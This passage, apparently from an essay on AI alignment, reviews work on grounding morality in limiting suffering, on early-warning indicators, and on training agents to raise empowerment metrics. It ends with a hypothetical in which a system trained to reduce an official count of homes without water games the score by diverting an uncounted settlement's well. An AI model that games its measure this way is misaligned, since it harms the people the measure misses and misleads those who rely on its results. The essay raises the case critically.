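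Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF's estimate that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and note that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A father in one of these places might ask how to punish his son so that he will obey. The system could warn him accurately about the harm, then give him honest, lawful and effective advice on how to do it. Kazeev and Phan say that developers would keep separate safety rules against answers that are lawful but harmful. Those rules would have to protect the boy, because the floor itself does not require the system to consider his interests.

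### Limiting suffering and keeping societies going

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) come closer to making need the basis of morality. They think there is no universal morality beyond limiting suffering and keeping societies viable. Limiting suffering has a biological basis, since pain, injury and hunger affect people everywhere. They compare the rest of morality to a computer's operating system, which may work well on one machine and badly on another.

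The two aims can conflict. Sornette and colleagues describe societies facing chronic scarcity that abandoned or killed some of their old people so that others would have enough to live on. They say these societies saw the practice as necessary and even virtuous. Suffering is on the short list of things that matter, but this doesn't protect the old, because nobody has said how much suffering a society may inflict to survive. It also matters whose view of the practice has come down to us, since the old people who were abandoned may not have thought it virtuous.

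Sornette and colleagues do not propose either aim as a training objective, because they doubt that anyone can write down a fixed morality for an AI system to follow. They recommend rules for deploying AI, such as audits, liability and limits on speed and scale. They also want early warning of power becoming concentrated or a society losing its ability to recover from shocks. One model for such indicators is critical slowing down, in which a system close to a tipping point takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. For example, food prices that once settled within a week of a transport strike might now take two months. A democratic government could respond to this warning by fixing its food supply, but a dictator could also use it to decide when to send in the army.

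### Reporting, advising and optimizing

An AI system can use an indicator in three ways. It might report that 300 homes in a city have no clean water, or advise the city where to lay new pipes. Engineers might also train it to reduce the number of homes without clean water and let it direct the work.

Systems that report conflict or need already exist, such as models that map poverty and code news of conflict. Researchers can also estimate empowerment, a quantity related to Heitzig and Potham's that is roughly how much control an agent has over what happens next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a way to estimate it for AI agents. Agents with higher estimates tended to perform better at their tasks, but having more options did not always make an agent more capable.

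Advisory systems exist for narrow purposes, such as the one that Togo used to choose aid recipients during the pandemic.

AI researchers often train systems to improve a measure, but the measure is seldom a society's conflict or unmet need. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to increase their own empowerment, and one agent learned to build a house in the survival game Crafter. Other researchers have given agents the task of empowering an individual person. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes algorithms for increasing a metric like Heitzig and Potham's for whole groups of people, and the behaviour that results. Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale tests of their newer objective to later work. Training a system to improve a measure also tends to make the measure less reliable, because the system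 may find ways to change the number without improving what it stands for.

These differences matter most to people the indicator misses. Suppose the survey of homes without clean water left out 40 families in an unofficial settlement, who share a single well. If a system only reports the figure, the families can point out the mistake and the city can correct it. If it gives advice, an engineer who knows the settlement can lay a pipe there anyway. But a system trained to reduce the official number would not be rewarded for helping these families, and it could improve its score by piping the water from their well to homes the survey counted.
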